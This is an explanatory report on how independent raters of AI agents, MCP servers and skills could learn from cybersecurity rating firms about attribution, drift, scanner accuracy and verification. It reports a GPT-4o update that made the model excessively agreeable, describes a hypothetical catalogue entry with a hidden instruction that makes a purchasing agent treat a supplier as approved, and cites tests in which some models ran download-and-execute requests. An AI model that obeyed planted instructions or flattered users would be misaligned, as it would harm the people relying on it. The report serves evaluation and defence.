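# Designing independent ratings of AI agents: lessons from cybersecurity rating firms

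## What security rating firms do and what AI raters grade

A security rating is a grade of how well an organisation protects its computer systems. The firms that sell these grades base them on what anyone can observe from the internet, without access to the organisation's internal systems and without asking its permission. The result is usually called an outside-in rating. Bitsight dates the business to its own start in 2011. Its best-known competitor, SecurityScorecard, followed in 2013, according to *SecurityScorecard*, a page by Intel Capital, one of its investors. Insurers and corporate buyers now act on both firms' grades.

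More recently, several organisations have started to grade AI models, AI agents (models connected to tools and instructions so that they can take actions to complete tasks) and the separately supplied components of agents in a similar way. A rater is an organisation that produces a grade and publishes or sells it. Raters in both fields face much the same questions: what exactly they are grading, whether their evidence is right, how a rated party can object, and who pays. Security rating firms have been trying to answer these questions for about fifteen years, with mixed success.

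### From signal to score

Security raters collect signals, attribute each signal to a company, judge how serious it is and combine the judgements into a score.

Bitsight (2026) uses sensors around the internet to pick up spam, break-in attempts and traffic from infected machines. It also sends harmless queries to other people's computers and records which services are open to the internet, what software runs them and how old that software is. It never tries to break in. SecurityScorecard works in much the same way, as its vice president for data science, Sohval, explains in *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025). The firm scans the whole of the older internet address space and adds about 40 outside data feeds. An automated tool that checks computers in this way is called a scanner, and a finding is one reported observation that counts towards the grade, such as an outdated server.

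A finding comes with a numerical internet address and usually no company name, so the rater looks it up in a map it keeps of each company's addresses and domain names, a step called attribution. Cloud providers reassign addresses, sometimes by the hour, so some findings are attributed to the wrong company. Sohval acknowledges that attribution can never be fully accurate.

The rater then has to decide how much each finding matters. Bitsight sorts findings into 26 categories and weights them based partly on which problems correlate with breaches and partly on guidance from standards bodies and public databases of known flaws. Signs of malicious software running on a company's machines account for 27% of the weight, ordinary upkeep such as patching and encryption settings for 70.5%, and employees' file sharing for 2.5%.

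A company with 100,000 employees will have more findings than a corner shop, so both firms correct for size. Sohval gives the example of a company with three "open resolvers", misconfigured name servers that attackers can use to flood a victim with traffic. This company is doing worse than its peers, because only 12% of companies of that size have any open resolvers, and those that do have two on average.

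Bitsight ranks each company against all the others in every category, multiplies the rankings by the category weights, adds up the results, and rescales the total to a range from 250 (worst) to 900 (best). In practice, scores run from 300 to 820, and Bitsight rounds them down to the nearest ten to avoid suggesting more precision than they have. SecurityScorecard gives a score out of 100 and a letter grade: A from 90, B from 80, C from 70, D from 60, and F below 60. A disclosed breach initially lowers a company's SecurityScorecard score by 10%, so a 90 drops to 81, and the penalty fades to nothing over 30 days.

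Both scales are relative, so a good score means only that a company looks better than the others. They also rely on what is visible from outside. Bitsight says it generally cannot observe how a company has set up its internal network or what defences lie behind a visible weakness. A company with one old server on the internet and strong protection behind it may be safer than its grade suggests. The case for using the grades rests on their predictive validity, the extent to which grades given now forecast harm recorded later. Both firms report that companies with low scores later suffer more breaches.

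### Who buys ratings

Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, trace the demand for security ratings to break-ins through suppliers and the growth of insurance against cyberattacks. Their first example is the American retailer Target, which met the legal and industry standards of the time. In late 2013, thieves used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small heating and air conditioning contractor, to enter Target's systems and take the card details of more than 40 million customers. A survey cited in the paper found that an average of 471 outside parties had access to an organisation's sensitive data.

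Few companies can send auditors to 471 firms, so a common substitute is a questionnaire that each supplier fills in about itself. A rating requires no cooperation from the supplier and is updated daily, and an insurer can look one up while pricing a policy. Companies also use ratings to check firms they might acquire, report to their boards and track their own scores.

Security rating firms rate far more companies than they sell to. According to Intel Capital's page, SecurityScorecard rates more than 12 million companies and over 30,000 organisations use its ratings, or about 400 rated companies for every user, so most of the companies it rates cannot have a contract with it. Hinton reports in *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside* (2026) that Black Kite, a competitor, monitors about 330,000 companies and sells to companies, insurers and brokers.

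By late 2025, 78% of enterprise risk professionals had adopted a ratings platform, according to Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025). The post says that procurement leaders and insurers use ratings as a "due diligence stick", and that this market upsets security chiefs more than any other its author has covered. A few months later, Forrester expected the scores to lose influence. Customers it interviewed for *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) wanted the data behind the scores to help them get problems fixed. A rater of AI agents should probably plan from the start to provide detailed findings along with its grades. A letter grade helps a buyer sort a long list, but the buyer needs the findings to raise specific problems with a supplier.

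### The principles of 2017

The rated companies complained most about secrecy. Rohan Amin, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, told Irrera and Oran of Reuters in June 2017 that the raters' methods were proprietary and that "there hasn't been transparency on how they go about creating the ratings". By then, more than two dozen companies, including several big banks, had organised through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Their effort produced the Chamber's two-page *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017).

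Beauchesne (2017), who ran the Chamber's work on national security, named the Fair Credit Reporting Act as the model. That is the American law under which people can see their credit files and dispute errors in them. She also gave a reason for wanting rules that had little to do with fairness to the rated: customers feed ratings into their own risk calculations, and a sudden change of method upsets those calculations. The six principles are:

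- Transparency: raters explain their methods and types of data well enough for customers and rated companies to follow, and every rated company can see its own rating and the data that moves it.
- Dispute, correction and appeal: a rated company can challenge its rating and supply corrected data, and the rater marks the rating as disputed until the matter is settled.
- Accuracy and validation: ratings rest on data or carry the label of expert opinion, and raters show how their scoring has performed in the past.
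- Model governance: raters give reasonable notice before they change the scoring method or the data, and explain the effect on existing ratings ("model" here means the scoring formula).
- Independence: buying from the rater, or declining to, has no direct effect on a company's rating.
- Confidentiality: raters protect what a company discloses during a dispute, do not publicise individual ratings, and do not hand third parties details that could lead directly to a break-in.

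Forty-two organisations signed the text. They included four firms that sold ratings (BitSight, FICO, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard) and companies that were subject to them, such as JPMorgan, Microsoft and Starbucks. Home Depot also signed, less than three years after it disclosed that thieves had entered its network with a supplier's password. A company in that position has reason to want its suppliers rated and to worry about its own rating.

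The principles say that rated companies "shall" have the right to challenge a rating, but only that raters "should" have a process for hearing the challenge, and they name nobody to enforce either. Five of the nine vendors that Forrester (2018) picked as the most important in the market do not appear among the supporters, and they are still absent from the longer list of 44 that Voci posted for the Chamber in *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (2022). Those that did join were slow to change. SecurityScorecard (2020) announced the publication of its scoring method almost three years after the principles came out, and called the step industry-leading. Forrester (2024) still named trust as the most important thing that ratings platforms had traditionally lacked.

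Most of the text applies to AI raters with little change, and the rule about details that could help an attacker applies unchanged. The exception is the rule against publicising individual ratings, because AI raters publish a large share of their grades. Security ratings go to the rater's customers, so a mistake in a public AI grade reaches more people, some of whom will never see the correction. The case for letting rated parties check the evidence early is therefore, if anything, stronger for AI.

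### What AI raters grade

Suppose a furniture maker has an AI agent that buys its supplies. The agent consists of five parts:

- a model, which the company rents from an AI developer over the internet;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's own staff wrote: buy from approved suppliers only, and ask a person before spending more than $2,000;
- an MCP server that searches suppliers' catalogues, written by a volunteer who gives the code away;
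- a second MCP server, from an accounting-software firm, that places orders and releases payments;
- a skill for comparing quotes, downloaded from a public collection.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. A skill can also require other software from several sources, and installing it then runs commands on the user's machine "on behalf of a manifest the user never read" (*Skills registry threat models*, 2026).

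When an employee types that varnish is running low, the model loads the skill, gets prices from the catalogue server, compares the offers and tells the payment server to order. Suppose a dishonest supplier has hidden a sentence in its catalogue entry instructing any AI that reads it to treat this supplier as approved. If the model follows that instruction, the company loses money, even though the catalogue server passed on the text and the payment server paid, as they were designed to. Testing either server alone might have found nothing wrong. The parts also change after testing. The developer may update the model without changing its name, and the volunteer may release new code at any time. Such a change in a rated system after grading is called drift.

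There are three kinds of AI rating. Non-profits publish scorecards of developers or products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades for their safety practices, and the Cloud Security Alliance runs RiskRubric, which Sima introduced in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (2025) as a set of A-to-F report cards for AI models. Companies that sell security products also publish grades. In *We tested 36,500 public MCP servers*, PointGuard AI gave letter grades to 36,527 servers whose code is public. Registry scanners check what a download site offers. On skills.sh, a site for skills, three security firms examine more than 60,000 skills, and the site hides those flagged as malicious from its search results, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

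The kinds overlap, since PointGuard AI also supplies one of the scanners for a new version of RiskRubric. Catteddu's *RiskRubric Updates* (2026) describes this version, which extends the scheme from models to MCP servers and whole agents.

The furniture maker might find separate grades for the purchasing agent's model, the model's developer and the catalogue server, plus a scan result for the skill. An outside rater normally won't see the system prompt, which contains the spending limit. A grade for an agent as a product would be closer to what the company needs, but it would still describe the product with the tools and instructions the rater chose.

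### Ratings, audits, certifications and benchmarks

An auditor, in the older sense of the word, works with the cooperation of the party under examination, reads its internal logs and documents, and compares what they find with stated criteria. Vercel calls the checks on skills.sh audits, but they are not audits in this sense. Keskin and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that need the subject's involvement from those that do not. An audit goes deeper than an outside-in rating but costs far more per company, which makes it impractical for 471 suppliers.

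A certification declares that something met a named standard on a certain date. The holder normally applied for it, and the result is pass or fail. A rating places many parties on a scale, with or without their consent, and changes when the evidence changes. Readers easily confuse the two, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers that the index's scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform in use.

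A benchmark measures how a model performs on a fixed set of test tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. Raters use benchmark results as evidence. The AI Safety Index, for example, includes several benchmarks among its 37 indicators, which also cover topics such as whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then assign a letter grade based on all the evidence. Rating begins when someone turns test results into a letter, which always requires judgement about what matters.

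AI raters rely less strictly on outside observation than security rating firms do. The Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies a questionnaire, and five answered. RiskRubric attacks the models it grades, and at its launch it used more than 200 hostile prompts on each, but Bitsight rules out anything resembling an attack. Attacking a model is much less risky than attacking a bank's network, because the rater can send prompts from its own account and a successful attack doesn't disrupt other people's work. An attack on a payment server in use could do so, so a rater of agents should test a copy of the server.

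### Precision, recall and false positive rate

PointGuard AI reported that 67% of the servers it scored had serious flaws that make them unsafe for business use. The reliability of such a figure depends on how often the scanner is right, which three measures describe. In an invented example, a scanner checks 1,000 MCP servers for hidden instructions that would make an agent leak data, and 50 of the servers actually contain such instructions.

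| | Hidden instruction | No hidden instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that have the problem (40 of 135, or about 30%). Recall is the share of items with the problem that the scanner flagged (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of items without the problem that the scanner flagged (95 of 950, or 10%).

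Seven in ten of this scanner's flags are false, even though the last two numbers look respectable. Sound servers outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are bad servers. If 500 of the 1,000 servers were bad, the same scanner would flag 400 of them and 50 sound ones, and its precision would rise to 89% without any improvement in the tool. A rater who quotes a false positive rate should therefore also quote precision and state how common the problem was among the items tested.

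In the table, 13.5% of items are flagged, but only 5% have the problem. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall gives the share with the problem (13.5% × 0.296 ÷ 0.8 = 5%). Without precision and recall, a reader cannot use a headline figure like 67% to estimate how many servers are unsafe.

The two kinds of error harm different people. If the catalogue server is among the 95 wrongly flagged, the volunteer who wrote it loses users over a fault it doesn't have. If it is among the 10 whose faults were missed, the furniture maker connects a faulty server to an agent that can spend money.

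## Defining the rated object and tying evidence to it

Security raters often attribute findings to the wrong company. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* reports that misattribution and the dispute process are the most common complaints its analysts hear from frustrated customers and rated companies. Some of these errors come from bad address records, and others happen because the rater never decided what it was grading.

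In 2019 a small firm, NormShield, graded the election systems of the 50 American states and announced that more than half had earned a C or below. According to ProPublica's *Report on Election Security Gains Attention and a Sharp Rebuke*, the firm's scan of Idaho covered the Department of Environmental Quality but not the state's voter registration site. None of the 200 addresses it scanned in Oklahoma were related to elections, and in Vermont it scanned a defunct domain. NormShield had taken its list of websites from an association of election directors and hadn't checked it. Its chief security officer argued that election offices share networks with other agencies, so a weakness in any state website still put elections at risk. That may be true in some states, but an outside scan can't show which ones, and a grade for a state's election systems should be based on evidence from at least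 one of them. NormShield now does business as Black Kite, according to Bitsight's *First Amended Complaint for Patent Infringement, False Advertising, and Deceptive Trade Practices*, part of a lawsuit between the two firms.

### How findings reach the wrong company

Raters start from public registration records to match internet addresses to companies. These records are a poor guide, as Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) explain in *Scoring the Unscorables*. There is no global directory of address ownership. Regional registries record who received each large block, but the records often identify only an internet provider, and nobody has to keep them up to date. A company can remain the registered holder of a block for years after it stops using the addresses, and its grade falls if someone else runs an outdated server there.

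Companies are also sometimes wrong about which infrastructure is theirs. Bitsight's *Keeping Your Reputation Safe* reports that many companies have infrastructure registered to them that they don't know about. A forgotten server is still a weakness, so a finding about it can be accurate even if the company didn't know the server existed.

Cloud hosting creates the same error much faster. Suppose a bank gives up a rented cloud server, and the cloud company reassigns the server's address to a games developer who leaves a database open to the internet. A rater whose map of addresses is a week old will attribute the open database to the bank. For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), researchers deployed over 3 million cloud servers in 101 days and received 1.5 million different addresses, according to Penn State. Some of the data that arrived at those addresses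 was potentially meant for earlier tenants, which suggests that others besides raters rely on outdated address records.

Mergers also move servers between companies, and *ASINT* (2025) notes that acquisitions and rebranding happen faster than administrators update the databases. Even with perfect records, the rater would have to decide whether a subsidiary counts as part of its parent. Palo Alto Networks' *Security Ratings Are a Dangerous Fantasy* gives the example of a large technology company whose network is in the 92nd percentile of the Fortune 500 by size. Without its subsidiaries, the company drops to the 84th percentile, and to the 40th if one counts only the addresses it uses for corporate purposes. Security raters correct for size, so moving the boundary changes both how many findings a company has and how many the rater considers normal. Palo Alto Networks maps companies' networks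 as a business and has an interest in making the raters' maps look bad, but its example would concern even a reader sympathetic to the raters.

Internet providers are the hardest case, because they are the registered holders of huge numbers of addresses that their customers use. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity Scoring Methodologies*, a post for the trade association USTelecom, Spalter complains that providers "get graded on their customers' cybersecurity practices". FICO and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce ran into this problem with an index of business cyber risk that they launched in 2018, and they left providers out after the providers objected.

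Bitsight initially defended the practice. Its *Control and Responsibility for IP Addresses and Domains* (2019) generally assigns the risk to the organisation on record, even for a fully isolated network, because a breach there would produce headlines about that organisation. Bitsight labelled such companies as service providers and let any company create a second rating that left out infrastructure it didn't consider its responsibility. The rule makes sense if the grade is meant to measure exposure to bad publicity, but a buyer choosing a cloud provider wants to know how well the provider runs its own systems.

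In 2022 Bitsight began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a different rule, which it has since extended to thousands of providers. Staff confirm that a company hands control of machines to its customers, then list the domain names the company itself controls. Software traces those names to addresses, and Bitsight excludes everything else from the rating, though users can still see the excluded findings. It hasn't gone as far with companies' test networks. Bitsight explains in *Testing related Networks* that it can't tell the purpose of some traffic from outside, so the addresses stay in the rating and the rated company can only add a comment.

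### Domain names as the identifier

Small firms often have almost nothing to scan because they rent their website, email and storage from cloud companies and own no IP addresses. Sarabi and colleagues count over 30 million small and medium-sized businesses in the United States and argue that IP address scans can't meaningfully assess a substantial fraction of them. A careless rater could mistake a lack of findings for good security.

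To solve this, Sarabi and colleagues identify a company by its domain name. Only one organisation can hold a domain name at a time, and breach reports are easier to match to a domain because they name a victim and not an address. A program visits the company's home page, follows up to nine random links within the site and up to nine links to privacy pages, and records the technologies it recognises. It found 55 technologies on the website of the genetic testing company 23andMe, including advertising trackers, a customer service chatbot and the software that runs the site. The crawl worked for more than 95% of the websites they tried, and they use the results to forecast breaches.

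This solves much of the matching problem, but a domain can lapse, as Vermont's did, or pass to a new owner. A company may also have dozens of domains, and an agency that never touches the payroll system may have built its public website. Bitsight now combines several kinds of evidence. Its paper *The Graph of Internet Assets* (2025) describes a system that links registrations to domain records, routing data, security certificates and logos, using examples that people have labelled. A rater of MCP servers could likewise check that the publisher's account, the code repository and the domain match before it names anyone as responsible. If they don't match, it should publish the finding against the server without naming the publisher.

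### What must stay fixed for an agent to have a grade

Deciding where an AI agent begins and ends is at least as hard. The furniture maker's purchasing agent might ignore the false sentence in the supplier's catalogue if it ran on a different model. The same mistake could cost far more if someone deleted the instruction to ask a person before spending more than $2,000, or nothing if the payment server could only draft orders for an employee to approve. A rater therefore can't grade "the purchasing agent" until it specifies the model version, the system prompt, the tools, each tool's permissions, and the remaining settings.

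In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call a safety claim "bound" if a later reader can work out exactly which configuration it was about, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may have been true of the system someone tested, but the reader cannot tell whether it applies to the system now running under the same name.

Most claims about models that a company runs on its own servers are not tied to a specific version, because the company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested "GPT-4o" a week earlier couldn't know whether the results still held.

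A dated model name does not fix this. Ristea and Mavroudis studied a label that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 labels by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, four of them dated. The most consistent name, a dated one, returned 37 different labels, and the least consistent returned 223. No single label accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

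The experiment shows that outsiders can't use the label to confirm that a model is unchanged, but not that the model's behaviour changed 223 times. A new label might reflect only different hardware. OpenAI has never fully documented what the label covers and has since marked it as deprecated.

Behaviour is harder to establish. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one failure is weak evidence of drift. A rater should repeat a test many times on both dates before reporting a change.

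Raters can detect changes more cheaply when a service returns the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compared these probabilities over time. Sending one token (a word or piece of a word) and asking for one back was enough to detect changes as small as a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned the probabilities. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider that knows a rater's probes could also tune a new model to answer them like the old one. They describe a stronger check, in which secure hardware signs each answer with proof of the configuration that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that commercial AI services mostly lack, so for now raters have to rely on probes.

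### How quickly MCP servers change

The best evidence on drift in agent components comes from the public MCP registry, where anyone can list a server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared consecutive versions on the three things the registry tracks: the description, the software packages and the remote addresses an agent connects to.

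Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. These were the most common changes:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan classes 40.6% of the servers as silently changed, meaning their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Roughly nine in ten of those had an edited description, and the edit could be as minor as a corrected typo. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and an agent that already uses the server isn't notified of either.

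The census also misses tool definitions, which matter most to an agent, because the registry doesn't store them. These definitions describe what each tool does and what information it needs, and the model uses them to select a tool. The volunteer could completely rewrite the catalogue server's tool definitions without leaving a trace in the registry. A rater therefore has to request the definitions from the server and keep its own copy.

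Among servers that changed, the median server first did so on the day it was published. Servers that changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious finding, though Kraishan's scanner produces many false alarms. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the serious findings to careless maintenance. If so, a rater could treat frequent changes as an easy-to-check sign that a server should be tested sooner, but shouldn't lower its grade for them, since a maintainer who fixes faults quickly also publishes many versions.

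Some servers disappear within days. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the internet for working MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla suggests that many were temporary: test deployments, free hosting that had restarted, or programs on developers' laptops.

That figure comes from one researcher and one three-day interval, and it excludes servers that run on the user's own machine. Some of the missing servers may have come back the next day. Over the previous three days, the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so the scan was probably detecting a varying share of the live servers. Even if the true rate is half as high, a rater that identifies servers by web address will soon have a catalogue full of dead entries.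 It will also lose track of faulty code that reappears at a new address, a problem Padilla warns about. Where the code is public, the rater should attach the grade to the code.

### Why component grades do not add up

High grades for an agent's components don't show that the agent itself deserves a high grade. Suppose the furniture maker finds an A for its model, catalogue server and payment server, and a clean scan for the skill. A hidden sentence in the catalogue can still redirect a payment, because nobody tested the two servers together. Neither averaging the grades nor taking the lowest one can replace that test.

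*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states part of this argument as a theorem. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities and calls the skill safe if every sequence of those capabilities is safe. Two skills together allow every sequence that either allows alone, plus new sequences that mix the two. If the combination is safe, each skill must therefore be safe, but two safe skills can still make an unsafe combination. In this model, adding a part can only add capabilities. Real agents also have parts that restrict others, such as a rule that a person must approve payments, so an assembled agent can be safer than its worst part as well as more dangerous than its best.

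*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often dangerous combinations of skills occur. It checked each of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading private files and sending data over the internet. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs were flagged because the two skills together had a risky combination. A human audit of 200 flagged cases suggested that only about 18% of the flags were real risks. The paper's central estimate, which assumes that overlapping flags on a pair are either all real or all false, is that about 4% of all pairs, or more than 8,000, were risky even though each skill had passed alone.

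Whether an agent acts on such a combination depends on its model. Wang and colleagues gave three versions of Claude the same pairs of skills and directly asked each one nine times to download a file and run it. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. In a separate trial, six models from other developers complied most often when no skills were installed. Skills determine what an agent can do, but a grade for a set of skills is little help in predicting its behavior unless the rater names the model.

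Combinations of skills can also fail on ordinary work. *CoSA* (2026) gave agents 60 requests that used several skills together and recorded security violations in 41 of them. When only one of the skills was available, 60 requests led to 5 violations. The agents completed 55 tasks in each condition, so a buyer who checked only whether the work got done would have missed the violations. Because the researchers selected the combinations, 41 in 60 is not an estimate for agents in general. Violations often occurred when one skill used another's output without the security conditions that this use required. The furniture maker's agent fails in the same way when it treats a supplier's description of itself as proof of approval.

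The software that connects the parts deserves particular attention. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of agent protocols and found that 30 of 43 security requirements could fail. The most critical logic was often in connecting software that neither protocol's security rules covered. The furniture maker's connecting software is its own setup, which no component rater has seen.

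A rater of agents should therefore make clear that component grades apply only to the components, and should test a complete agent before grading it. It can't test every combination, since 651 skills alone produce more than 200,000 pairs. An automated check for risky combinations can help it choose which ones to test, starting with those people use most. The rater should also publish its tests where this wouldn't help attackers, so that the furniture maker can run them on a copy of its agent with its own system prompt.

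### What to record with every grade

Each grade should come with a record that lets readers check whether the grade applies to the system they are looking at. For files, the simplest identifier is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different string. If a model or server runs on someone else's machines, the rater has no file to hash and must record what it can observe.

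If the furniture maker commissioned a test of its purchasing agent, the record might look like this:

| Item | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, dated model name, settings, and answers to a fixed set of probes on the test date |
| System prompt | Hash, with the full text available to the furniture maker |
| Catalogue server | Release number, hash of the code, hash of the tool definitions |
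| Payment server | Host address and hash of the tool definitions, since the code is private |
| Skill | Hash of the whole package and of the software it installs |
| Permissions | Payments to approved suppliers; a person approves anything above $2,000 |
| Test date | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2026 |

A public grade for a commercial agent needs the same record, with a standard system prompt and set of tools that the rater publishes in full.

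The 30-day expiry is a judgement, because none of these studies measured how long a grade stays accurate. A short period makes sense for an agent with remotely hosted parts, which can change without notice. Code with a matching hash can keep its grade longer, but the rater should still set an expiry date because researchers keep finding new ways to attack old code.

Some changes should suspend a grade before it expires. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for companies that run agents. When the provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. An outside rater can't switch off someone else's agent, but it can suspend its own grade and mark it "changed since testing". It should do so when the model version, system prompt, code, host or a tool definition changes, or when the agent gains a permission. A shift in the model's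 answers to the probes should first prompt repeat tests, because it may be chance. A rewritten registry description needs only a quick comparison, because fully retesting servers after every such edit would take most of the rater's time.

When a rater has too little evidence, it should publish "not rated" and give the reason. Kraishan could obtain code for only two-thirds of the registry's servers and left the rest out of the security figures instead of counting them as clean. A server that disappears before testing ends should also be "not rated", as should an agent whose tools the rater couldn't identify. Raters will be tempted to fill these gaps because customers like wide coverage. NormShield, for example, assumed that states that hadn't replied to its email had no objections, but some had mistaken the email for spam.

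## Checking that a reported weakness is real

Once a rater has tied a finding to the right company or version, it still has to check whether the finding describes a real problem. Suppose it scans the accounting-software firm that runs the furniture maker's payment server, and the reply includes the version number of a program with a known flaw. That suggests a weakness, but the firm may have repaired the program. Or it may have switched off the feature that contains the flaw, so that an attacker can't reach it.

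Ratings often merge three different claims about a weakness. A weakness is "possible" when the rater has only seen a sign of it, "confirmed" when a check has shown that it exists, and "exploitable" when a test has shown that an attacker could use it in a stated setting. A buyer may well want to hear about possible weaknesses, but a grade or headline that treats them as confirmed is misleading.

### Black Kite's scan of AI suppliers

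In November 2026 Black Kite (2026) released a report on the security of companies that supply AI products. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) says that Black Kite scanned 18,160 of these companies from outside and flagged 34.2% for at least one critical unpatched vulnerability. Black Kite got this figure by version matching, which means reading a program's version number and looking it up in a list of known flaws. Its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, told Hinton that a match is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

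His main reason is the backported fix. Developers usually repair a flaw in version 2.4 of a program by putting out a new release, say 2.5. Customers who depend on 2.4 may not want everything else that changed in 2.5, so their supplier adds only the repair to 2.4. Their copy no longer has the flaw, but its version number is still 2.4. Black Kite uses build numbers and other details where it can see them, but often it can't.

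For one flaw, Black Kite went further. Rapid Reset lets an attacker overload a web server until it goes offline, and it works only if the server has HTTP/2 (the second version of the web's transfer protocol) switched on. Version matching flagged 2,902 companies. Black Kite then tested their systems for HTTP/2:

| Result of the test | Companies | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 on | 963 | 33% |
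| HTTP/2 off on every system checked | 1,059 | 36% |
| Could not check | 880 | 30% |

The 880 companies sit behind content delivery networks, other firms' servers that pass traffic to a website, so the test couldn't reach their own machines. Of the other 2,022 companies, 963 (48%) were exposed. A rater should publish both percentages, because the true share could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the 880 is exposed, to 64%, if all of them are.

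Black Kite calls the 963 confirmed, which is slightly too strong. The test showed that HTTP/2 was on, but not whether the company had installed a backported fix, so some of the 963 may be safe.

Still, Black Kite counted only those 963 in its results, which lowered its figures. It reported that 9.8% of the suppliers had a flaw from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Rapid Reset is in that catalogue, so the figure would have been at least 16% if Black Kite had counted every version match, and 5.5% if it had left Rapid Reset out.

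Dikbiyik described no similar test for the other findings. Nobody outside the company can say how far the 34.2% would shrink with such tests. The 48% can't be used to estimate this, because many flaws don't depend on a feature that an outsider can check. Some insurers already use Black Kite's data in underwriting.

Reports tend to omit the caveat. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) presented possible weaknesses as confirmed by using the word "has". Black Kite isn't always careful either. In May it described its tags for individual suppliers as showing "confirmed exposure", according to SecurityBrief's *Black Kite says 58 CVEs pose critical supply threat* (2026). The firm's researchers reviewed 1,240 high-priority flaws from 2025 by hand, up from 780 the year before, because they consider standard severity scores insufficient, as Black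 Kite's *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (2026) explains. But such a review mostly shows which flaws matter, and the rater still has to check a particular supplier to show that it has one of them.

Some checks take little effort. For example, when Black Kite finds an employee's login among stolen records, it tests whether the mailbox still receives mail. Even if it does, Dikbiyik calls the finding "a question to put to the supplier, not proof of a breach".

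### How the setting changes severity

A tool with inside access can read version numbers directly, but its severity ratings can still be wrong. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) had an AI agent investigate how an attacker would realistically use each of 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had graded "high" in eight live cloud environments. The agent changed the severity of 75.1% of the findings, lowering it for 58.5% and raising it for 16.6%.

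Most of the findings the agent lowered were accurate but concerned something an attacker couldn't easily use. Often the flagged item had nothing attached to it or wasn't reachable from the internet. In one case a service contained a vulnerable package, but no copy of the service was running. The agent lowered that finding only to "medium", because someone could restart the service. In another environment, where the package was in use, the agent raised a finding under the same rule to "critical".

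The platforms miss this because they assign severity by rule. Goldberg and Engelberg looked at 599 rules that had produced 99,073 findings, and each rule gave all its findings the same severity. Better rules wouldn't solve the problem, because for 62 of the 138 rules they examined more closely, the agent lowered the severity of some findings and raised the severity of others, usually within a single environment.

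Goldberg and Engelberg then queried the live systems on one of the two platforms to check the agent's facts. The deciding fact was correct for 99.4% of the verdicts they could check, or 81.8% if every unchecked verdict counts as wrong. This supports the agent's facts more than its severity ratings. They had no records of later attacks, so they can't show that the lowered findings were less dangerous. Goldberg and Engelberg both work for Sola Security, which built the agent. The 75% is best read as a sign of how often the setting matters, not as the platforms' error rate.

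About half of the agent's verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the flagged item, including data held by other security products. An outside rater can see almost none of this evidence from the internet, so it should rarely describe a weakness as exploitable. It should also adopt the agent's rule that an empty search result isn't evidence of safety, because the data may never have been collected.

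The same caution applies to AI components built on old software. Goldberg and Engelberg cite a manual study of 60 software projects in which up to 73.3% of those with outdated dependencies were not exposed to the flaws in them. If the furniture maker's catalogue server includes an old image library, the rater needs to check whether the server ever uses the faulty part. Raters of AI components have an advantage over security raters here because they can read the volunteer's public code.

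### What the firms have improved

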